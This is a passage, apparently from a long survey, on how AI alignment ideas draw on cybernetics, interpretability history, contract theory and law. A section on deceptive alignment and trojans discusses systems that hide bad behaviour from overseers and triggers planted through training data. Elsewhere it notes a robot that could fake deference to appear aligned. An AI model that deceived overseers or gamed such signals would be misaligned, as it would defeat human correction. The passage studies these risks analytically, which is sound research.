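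Singh and colleagues tested the new barrier on a tiny network with two tokens, a toxicity limit of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. Neither method crossed the limit, but 1.3% of the 150 trials with the new barrier broke the margin. The theorem rules that out for a controller that adjusts continuously. The simulation adjusted in steps, which they consider a plausible cause. They leave pretrained models such as GPT-2 to future work, because their equations omit the separate layers and other features of such models.

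## Cybernetics on regulators, models and goals

*Cybernetics* is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Its researchers have long asked whether a good regulator always needs a model of the system it regulates. They also wrote about learning machines, goals and the limits of control decades before anyone spoke of AI alignment.

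### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the belief that people can always correct a machine because they built it. One of its examples is a checkers program that learned from past games by adjusting the weights of board features. After 10 to 20 hours, the program could beat its programmer.

Wiener thought people might one day let such machines decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". It might also act so fast that people would not know when to turn it off until it was too late. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose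 is the one they really want.

Wiener described most of what alignment researchers now call outer alignment: a system that learns to maximise a score, a score that is a poor proxy, and overseers who can't keep up. He also noticed that when a machine's learning is automated, its designers don't really understand how it reaches its conclusions. But in his examples the machine pursues the purpose people gave it. He didn't consider goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. He also didn't describe a machine that behaves well to gain trust, although he came close when he wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

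Alignment researchers have quoted the article. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues opened their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Wiener's sentence about purpose. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes other passages and notes how much they overlap with the site's discussions of AI risk.

### The law of requisite variety

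In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the best-known theorem in cybernetics. It can be illustrated with a game in which one of four equally likely rows is chosen at random. A player sees the row, then picks a column, trying to make the outcome vary as little as possible.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

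If she answers 1 and 3 with α, and 2 and 4 with β, the outcome is always a or c. She can't guarantee a single outcome, because each outcome appears only once in each column, so with two columns at most two disturbances can end in the same outcome.

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* is

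H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

In the game, that gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which the player achieves. The bound holds because anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, so the two together must carry at least 2 bits. The response carries at most 1 bit, which leaves at least 1 bit for the outcome.

The law holds only if, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. An off switch breaks this condition because a machine that is off does nothing whatever the disturbance, so one response may be enough for all of them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls the law a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Later writers don't always state it accurately. Ashby's inequality sets no upper limit on a regulator's states, but Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide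 a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, add that a regulator also does badly if it has many more states than the system.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulating a system well requires making a model of it. In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of that outcome.

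Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes acts so as to produce outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. It could then shift probability to whichever of the two is already more common overall, which would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy. But an optimal regulator can't lower the entropy any further. Every action that it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it may as well always take the same one. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the system's state:

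action = h(state)

That is the whole theorem. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators aren't models in this sense, but called those regulators unnecessarily complex.

Few people would call such a function a model. The best player in Ashby's game counts as one, even though she responds to disturbances 1 and 3 in the same way. If one column had the same outcome in every row, she could always choose it without looking at the disturbance, and this constant rule would count as a model too. A regulator can also achieve low entropy and still fail, as a thermostat does if it holds a living room at exactly 50°C. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He added that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it doesn't need to reconstruct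 that state.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a sense in which the slogan is true of every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

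This generality means that the model may be trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that a designer should always start by building a model.

### Conditions that force a real model

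Control engineers had a stricter result by 1976. Take the pole from the previous section, with a = b = 1 and k = 3, and add a steady wind that pushes with a force of 1:

x′ = x + u + 1, with u = −3x

This gives x′ = −2x + 1, so the pole settles at a lean of 0.5. Suppose the controller also adds up the lean over time in a second variable y, so that y′ = x, and applies u = −3x − y. The system can then come to rest only when x = 0, because otherwise y would still be changing. At rest, y = 1, which is the force of the wind. When the pole is upright, y stays constant by itself, as the wind does.

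Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general rule, the *internal model principle*. If a linear controller removes a persistent error completely, and still does so after small changes to the system, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. If the wind rises and falls in a regular rhythm, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency. Virgo and colleagues describe the principle as control theory's version of the good regulator idea. But the principle requires a model of the wind, not of the pole, so a reader who takes "internal model" to mean a model of the controlled system commits the jingle fallacy.

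Wentworth's repair gives different conditions. Suppose a gambler reads a weather report and can keep only a short note about it. Later, she is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the price is always $0.50, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything, the note has to record the probability of rain, but nothing else from the report. At a price of $0.15, for example, she should buy the ticket if the report implies a 20% chance of rain but not if it implies 10%.

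In general, the regulator receives information in two stages and must act optimally after the second. The later information determines its task. If the tasks vary so much that any two different sets of beliefs would sometimes call for different actions, the smallest memory that allows optimal action holds exactly the regulator's probabilities for the state of the system. These probabilities are a model in the ordinary sense. However, real agents seldom act optimally or keep their memories as small as possible.

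### World models in general agents

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss this question in terms of *world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they use the term for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and that the underlying idea has a long history in AI and control. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term for an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

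They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n steps, and that succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They proved that anyone who can question such an agent can recover each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, both goals may involve taking action a in state s a hundred times, but one requires that s′ follow at most r times and the other that it follow more than r times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. If P = 0.3, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" until r reaches 30, then switches to "at most r", which gives an estimate of 30/100.

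However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But these agents planned with an explicitly learned model, so the experiment shows that a model can be extracted from behaviour but doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one.

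Richens and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem but not Francis and Wonham. They say the theorem shows only that an optimal regulator follows a deterministic policy, and they cite Wentworth's criticism of it. Wentworth's repair of the theorem already contained the idea that a wide range of possible tasks forces an agent to keep a model. Richens and colleagues' proof adds a good deal to that by covering imperfect agents, making no assumption about memory, and recovering the true probabilities with a known margin of error.

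The theorem still doesn't establish what happens inside the agent, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A huge table listing the right move for every goal would contain the same information, but an agent that looked up its moves there wouldn't be using that information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they see only in part. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. An agent that randomises still reveals a model, but a less accurate one.

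### Does a rolling ball have a goal?

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl qualifies. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball there makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Water in a capped bottle doesn't qualify, because it just stays where it is.

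Flint compares this definition with ideas from Yudkowsky, Eric Drexler, and Demski and Garrabrant, and says it is very close to a dynamical system with attractors. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* comes even closer to the definition. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Ashby wrote that isolated systems governed by fixed rules move towards equilibria, which are exceptionally resistant to change. Shalizi points out that this is too strong, because some chaotic systems never settle. Flint avoids that mistake by treating optimizing systems as a special class, but his satellite examples conflict. He first gives a satellite as an example of a system that doesn't optimize, since it never returns to its old orbit after a push, and later uses one to illustrate a stable cycle.

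Older accounts of goal-directed behaviour were mostly meant to exclude things like a ball rolling downhill. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow limited purpose to objects that supply the energy for their own behaviour. The ball supplies none, so it doesn't qualify. They also attached special importance to behaviour that negative feedback corrects.

Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 account, which Conant and Ashby adopted, compares a disturbance with the response to it. When a pheasant flies past a hunter, its angle of flight affects both where the bird will be and how the hunter aims, and the two match so that the shot hits. The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for *plasticity*, which means that a system can reach its goal by different routes, and *persistence*, which means that it compensates for disturbances. A ball in a bowl has both, so Sommerhoff and Nagel also required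 that the disturbance and the response be independent, meaning that the laws of nature would allow other combinations. This requirement excludes the ball, because its position in the bowl determines the force that pushes it back, but not a heating system, because an electrician could wire the thermostat backwards so that the furnace came on whenever the room was hot.

Flint has a similar test, *retargetability*, which asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. A change to a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no such change would redirect the ball alone. A thermostat with a heavy mechanical linkage passes Nagel's test but not Flint's, because no microscopic change could retarget it. Flint also treats retargetability as a matter of degree, and uses it to describe optimizing systems, not to decide which systems count as optimizing.

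Flint's concept of an optimizing system is broader than goal-directed behaviour, and is largely a rediscovery of an idea of Ashby's. Flint's main addition is to connect it with embedded agency. If we look at the whole system, we don't have to decide which part of a growing tree does the optimizing.

### How cybernetics dropped out of view

The term "artificial intelligence" is part of the explanation. The computer scientist John McCarthy later wrote that he had invented it partly to escape association with cybernetics, and to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Researchers who joined the new field had little reason to read the cybernetics literature.

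Cybernetics also faded partly because its ideas succeeded. In *Cybernetics* (1996), Shalizi described it as a science that had dissolved into others. Neuroscientists, engineers and cognitive scientists took over its useful ideas, and what remained was too general to hold together as a subject. He assumed then that everyone who needed an idea such as feedback already had it, but in 2021 he added that this had been too optimistic. Ashby influenced Herbert Simon and many others, yet when Shalizi first wrote about Ashby in the 1990s, it was almost impossible to find anything substantial on his work.

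The 1970 paper on the good regulator theorem is widely cited, but its proof is hard to check. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper and calls it notoriously unfriendly to readers, with non-standard notation and no clear statement of what it proves.

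## Interpretability research under two sets of names

Most alignment researchers started work after cybernetics had faded, so they had some excuse for missing it. They had less excuse in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. From about 2021, two communities studied the same kind of language models with much the same methods, often without reading each other's work.

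The older interpretability community came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two communities separated. Both researchers had published in NLP, which may colour their view of who deserves credit.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each input. They also mapped which words a model attends to and looked for single neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax. They held their first workshop on the subject in 2018, and the main NLP conference added a track for it in 2020.

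Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he worked on image classifiers. In computer vision, interpretability then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Researchers were losing confidence in these maps, and Olah has said he wanted to set his approach apart. He studied *circuits*, groups of connected neurons that do a particular job, such as detecting curves. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this approach was new in computer vision.

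In 2021, researchers from Olah's project, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models. Their goals and methods continued existing work in NLP. Until mid-2023, the community that formed around them shared most of its results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed and were annoyed when its papers began to reach conferences. Jacob Andreas wrote on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper ignored about five years of work on its subject, including direct precedents.

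Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- research that identifies the causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- any research by the community that grew out of Olah's project
- all research on interpreting AI systems, and language models in particular

The third meaning depends on who wrote a paper, not on what they did, so some classifications were odd. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with it. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a network into another and watches what changes. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Methods similar to the saliency methods that Olah wanted to leave behind are also back in use as mechanistic tools.

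### Three features in two dimensions

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, listed ideas that he thought AI safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed. He wrote most about *polysemanticity* and *superposition*, which he matched with the older term *entanglement*. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

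Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used very small networks to show how this can work. Suppose a network must store three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), in only two numbers, and then recover them. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane, at 120° to the other two. The network recovers the features by computing

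x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Here x lists the three features, the columns of W are the three directions, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The full model also adds a constant to each reading. Two directions at 120° have a dot product of −½, so each feature that is present lowers the other two readings by ½.

| Features present | Readings before ReLU | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
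| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference. Two features that occur together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features are *sparse*, meaning each is usually absent.

If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error over all three is about 0.004. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, but the error would then be 0.0475, about twelve times as large. If each feature is present 90% of the time, the triangle's error is about 2.3 and the simpler scheme's is 0.09.

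### Superposition and entanglement

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and discussed related concepts in neuroscience, mathematics and deep learning. Casper pointed out that Arora and colleagues had already used the word in 2016, when they described the vectors of ambiguous words as superpositions.

Work on entanglement goes back to about 2012, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged researchers to build networks that *disentangle* the factors behind their data. Ideally, one neuron would track an object's rotation and another the lighting. Casper calls a representation entangled whenever neurons and concepts don't match one to one. The triangle is entangled by that definition because it has three features and only two neurons.

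But a representation can be entangled without superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activity of two neurons equally, and a second feature raises the first neuron and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the two features' directions are at right angles, so measuring along them recovers both features exactly. This doesn't work for the triangle, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another. Superposition is thus a special case of entanglement. Research on entanglement also tended to assume that a few important factors explain the data, whereas superposition is useful when there are many features and each is rare.

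The neuroscientists' term "distributed representation" is ambiguous in a way that "superposition" isn't. Suppose 16 pictures combine four shapes with four colours. A brain could represent them with four shape neurons and four colour neurons, or with only four neurons in a binary code, since 2⁴ = 16. People call both schemes distributed, but only the binary code has fewer neurons than the eight features (the shapes and colours), as in superposition.

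The closest match is *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Its algorithms may use any amount of computation, while the toy network has a single layer in which to recover the features, so limits on the algorithms also apply to the network. Elhage and colleagues used this to show that storing n features, each present with probability p, takes a number of dimensions at least proportional to

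n × p × log(1/p)

For a given p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Making the features ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the minimum number of dimensions needed for a given number of features by a factor of about 6.7.

Elhage and colleagues borrowed the idea and at least one theorem, and credited their sources. They also showed that ordinary training can produce superposition and developed a theory of when it does. Casper's criticism is stronger against some of the earlier papers from Olah's circle, which barely mentioned the work on entanglement.

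In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, an AI safety research podcast host, Casper conceded that the later citations exist but criticized the community's reading habits. His example was another Anthropic paper, which reduced polysemanticity by making the neurons in a layer compete. Entanglement researchers had long used such competition, known as lateral inhibition, along with several other remedies. Filan replied that the paper mentions lateral inhibition. Casper agreed that its authors probably knew the earlier work, but thought their readers would hear about this one technique and miss the rest. He had also listed about twenty papers whose tools he thought engineers could use to find or fix faults in networks. Most came from outside the safety community, though he called the selection subjective.

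### Probes, programs and causal tests

Casper's list also included *contrast-consistent search*, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It trains a classifier on a language model's activations for pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, without revealing which is true. The classifier must give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1 and must not settle on ½ for both. Casper thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name, and objected to calling the method unsupervised because somebody has to supply the pairs. He described these points as nitpicks, and Burns and colleagues did call their classifier a probe. The method is a kind of probing, though its training rule may be new, so the usual warnings about probes apply. For example, a classifier could satisfy both conditions by tracking what most people believe instead of what is true.

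Casper's comparison of circuit research with *program synthesis* is much looser. He divided the work of explaining a network into proposing a hypothesis about what it computes and testing that hypothesis. He likened the first step to three established problems in computer science:

- program synthesis, which starts from a description of the task
- program induction, which starts from examples of inputs and outputs
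- programming language translation, which starts from an existing program

All three are hard, so he expected circuit research to succeed only where a person could guess the program anyway. One reader correctly objected that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Computer scientists had no general method for turning a trained network into a readable program, so circuit researchers had no existing method to rename. Filan added that someone studying a network has all three kinds of information at once. He also thought partial tools might help, just as a type checker catches some of a program's errors without translating it.

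Casper's comparison works better as a prediction of difficulty. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reported that automated circuit discovery could find the parts of a network relevant to a task but could not explain what each part does.

Another reader suggested adding *causal scrubbing*, which the safety group Redwood Research introduced in 2022, and comparing it with *causal abstraction*, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues had been applying to neural networks since 2020. Both test an explanation by swapping activations between runs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that one internal unit holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. If the claim is right, replacing that unit's activation with its activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should change the output to 12, the sum of 4,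 5 and 3.

- Geiger's test, the *interchange intervention*, could replace the unit's activation with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the claim is right, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
- Causal scrubbing would replace it with the activation from a run such as 0, 3 and 9, where the first two numbers have the same sum as before. If the claim is right, the output stays at 6. Causal scrubbing also replaces everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from random inputs. Otherwise a unit that the network never uses would pass the test.

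These are two versions of the same idea, and Geiger's came first. It is less clear whether the later version was a rediscovery. The reader who proposed the pair suggested this only as a possibility and had not looked closely.

### Deceptive alignment and trojans

A *deceptively aligned* system behaves well in training because it understands that people would otherwise change it, and it intends to pursue its own goal later. A *trojan* is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a system, for example by tampering with its training data, so that a rare trigger sets off bad behaviour. Casper considered detecting and fixing deceptive alignment to be almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing trojans.

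He told Filan that an engineer needn't care much whether a system hides its faults on purpose. In either case, the faults are hard to find because they appear only on inputs that nobody tries during testing. In an example from Paul Christiano, a system misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. Testers who could only give the system inputs and read its outputs would have almost no chance of finding the fault.

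Another reader objected that deception depends on how a system reasons, and that a deceptive system may not behave very differently from an honest one. An image classifier that labels anything with a certain sticker on it as a cat has a trojan, but it has no goal to conceal. A deceptively aligned system may have no fixed trigger. It could misbehave whenever it expects to get away with it, and change its plans when its overseers change their methods. Casper made the two terms match by using a broad definition of deception that leaves out the system's reasons.

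Trojans are still useful for testing interpretability tools, because the experimenter who planted one knows what the tool should find. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. A tool that misses a planted trigger probably won't catch a system that deliberately hides its goals. Finding the trigger doesn't show that the tool would catch such a system, because that is a harder task.

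### Have the two literatures merged?

Researchers who use the two sets of names largely cite each other's work. Casper, Nanda and Geiger co-wrote a review with Sharkey and others that credits NLP researchers with introducing probes. The review also treats contrast-consistent search as a form of probing and lists interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as related techniques.

Work on superposition now draws openly on older mathematics. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes AI safety researchers as importing compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) explains that compressed sensing alone isn't enough because it requires knowing how the features were combined, and nobody knows this for a trained network. Researchers therefore need *sparse coding*, which has to find both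 the features' directions and their values.

The communities themselves merged more slowly. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the newcomers still preferred machine-learning conferences and their own workshops to NLP venues, and that the division still led to duplicated research. But they also credited the newcomers with making the whole field popular. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants, students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and many NLP researchers had adopted the label for their own work.

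### Old warnings about new tools

Since 2023, the most popular tool for finding features in superposition has been the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of only a few of those directions. NLP researchers had published sparse, interpretable word vectors by 2018.

They had also learned to distrust high scores from probes. In 2018 and 2019, several groups found that probes often seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained network's vectors, so a probe could evidently score well without revealing anything the network had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that sparse autoencoders inherit many of the criticisms of probes.

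Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues confirmed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and tried four designs of autoencoder. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the fourth design found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

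Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

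The older experiments randomised the representation under study, whereas these randomised parts of the tool, but the logic is the same. A score can't show that a tool has found real features if a version with a restricted ability to learn them scores just as well. One of the restricted versions still left some room for learning, because each direction could move up to about 37° from its random starting point. Trained autoencoders may still find real features, but these measures can't be used to determine whether they do.

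On the causal editing test, the partly random autoencoders did as well as the trained ones. This is the most awkward result, because NLP researchers had recommended causal tests as the remedy for probes that pick up mere correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues repeat that advice.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies similar controls to benchmarks. It includes 35 trained autoencoders as well as some with random weights, one with a shuffled dictionary, and a perfect one built from the true features of artificial data. If a benchmark doesn't rank the perfect autoencoder well above the random and shuffled ones, its ranking of the trained ones can't be trusted.

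## Papers that apply contract theory, law and moral philosophy to alignment

Interpretability researchers duplicated each other's work because two communities weren't reading the same papers. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by applying a whole established field, such as contract theory, law or voting theory, to alignment and crediting it fully. Most of these ideas are borrowed, so the main question is how much of the older field still holds for AI systems.

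### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A *complete contingent contract* specifies what an agent will receive for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that people can hardly ever write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas on Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions are incomplete in the same way, so a misspecified reward is a routine result and not just poor engineering. They listed parallel causes:

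| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Nobody can foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering and design cost too much |
| Courts can't verify some facts | No known method can learn some tasks |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties leave gaps for a court to fill | Designers leave gaps for a third party to fill |
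| A party hides information or stays vague on purpose | Designers hide information from the system, or the system protects its reward |

The first two rows match well. The third matches less well, because a court may not know whether a worker made an effort, while a designer may see everything a robot does and still not know how to score it. The last row is the weakest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that designers don't bargain with machines over rewards, and hiding information from a network to help it generalise is not much like hiding a defect from a buyer.

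One remedy for hidden effort in contract theory is to sell the firm to the agent. The gold mine discussed earlier yields 1500 on average if the worker makes an effort, which costs the worker 10, and 1000 otherwise. If the owner sells the mine to the worker for 1490, the worker keeps all the gold and so will make the effort, and the owner does as well as if effort were visible. But the worker must be able to afford the price and must not mind the risk of finding only 500.

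For an AI system, selling the firm would mean giving it the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down. A mine's new owner gets the gold even if nobody has described it, but a robot gets only the rewards that someone has specified. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which a system that tags photographs is also rewarded for the company's wider results, such as advertising revenue, recruitment and the absence of bad publicity. Google's software once labelled black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company in all three ways. These measures would penalize some errors more heavily, but they are still proxies, and a company's interests differ from those of its users.

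Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known example is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. It learned its route when the room was empty, and when a vase is later placed in the way, it knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference by *implied terms*, obligations that courts and custom add to a contract's stated terms. The worker expects that if she broke the vase, she would have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. She also knows when the terms change, for example that nobody will care about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

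They conclude that an AI system should learn to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and treat that condemnation as a penalty, instead of having designers try to write these norms into its reward. Only part of the human arrangement carries over, because fines and lost jobs don't deter a robot, so designers would have to build in something that functions like guilt. Language models have since learned a great deal about human customs from text, but a system can predict what people would condemn without taking it into account when it acts.

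Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede, as LaCroix also stresses, that human agents have their own goals while designers choose an AI system's goal. But they argue that a conflict of interest returns as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. For systems that might resist correction, they propose using Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which able workers prove their ability by getting an education that less able workers would find harder to get. A badly aligned robot loses more by being overruled than a well-aligned one does, so a robot's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment. They also note that a robot could exploit this by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

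### Dworkin's judge and Constitutional AI

Courts fill the gaps in contracts and statutes, and legal philosophers have long argued about how they should. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to use law in designing AI systems: the systems can obey the content of laws, use legal methods of interpretation, or take legal concepts as a model for trust and cooperation. For example, a system that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to software. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" that complements other methods. Some parts of the law, such as crimes that depend on intent, don't transfer easily to AI, and someone has to decide which country's laws apply.

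In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that law and alignment have the same structure. One of his two main comparisons uses Ronald Dworkin's theory of how judges should decide hard cases. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and earlier courts have kept out a motorcycle and a delivery van but admitted an electric wheelchair. A judge must now decide whether to allow an electric bicycle.

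1. *Fit*: She considers theories that might explain the earlier decisions. "Anything with a motor is banned" fails because of the wheelchair. "Anything that arrives on a Monday is banned" might match the record by luck, but Dworkin would reject it too, because it states no principle of justice.
2. *Justification*: Two theories remain. If the rule protects walkers from fast machines, the bicycle must stay out. If it protects quiet and clean air, the bicycle may come in. She chooses the theory that shows the law in its best moral light.

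Caputo compares this theory to *Constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. A language model writes pairs of answers, another model judges which answer better follows a written list of principles, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In Caputo's comparison, fit corresponds to *pretraining*, when a model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text, and justification corresponds to the later training on principles.

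The analogy is loose. Caputo points out that Dworkin's judge already uses moral principles at the stage of fit, whereas pretraining takes in nearly everything. A more serious difference is that precedents bind a judge because courts decided them, so she must sometimes follow decisions she disagrees with. Training text has no such authority over a model. If the most likely continuation of a prompt is a recipe for anthrax, the developers want the model to write something else. A judge's decision also becomes a precedent, with published reasons, but a model's answer to one user normally doesn't affect its answer to the next. Finally, Dworkin assumes a judge who is trying to decide correctly, so his theory doesn't help with a system that only pretends to follow its principles.

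The two fields do share the problem of vague principles. Caputo describes an experiment by Sandipan Kundu and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity. It recognised harmful answers better than a model trained on human feedback, but the researchers warned that an AI given such a principle has to interpret it for itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made much the same point, that rules can't settle how people should interpret them.

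Caputo therefore suggests that developers could rank the principles, so that majority opinion counts for less when basic rights are at stake, and attach decided cases to each principle to make its meaning more definite. Both proposals are sensible, but he presents them as ideas for experiments and has no results. Dworkin doubted that anyone could fully specify such judgements. He conceded that each judge comes to rely on personal rules of thumb, partly by "feel or instinct". Kolt and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI systems could not yet do the moral reasoning Dworkin's method needs, though they expected improvement.

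Caputo also says alignment researchers have been "rediscovering what law knows", but his own examples look more like borrowing. Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A team at the University of Washington, which proposed guiding AI systems with a collection of decided cases, cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on reasoning by analogy.

### Combining the preferences of people who disagree

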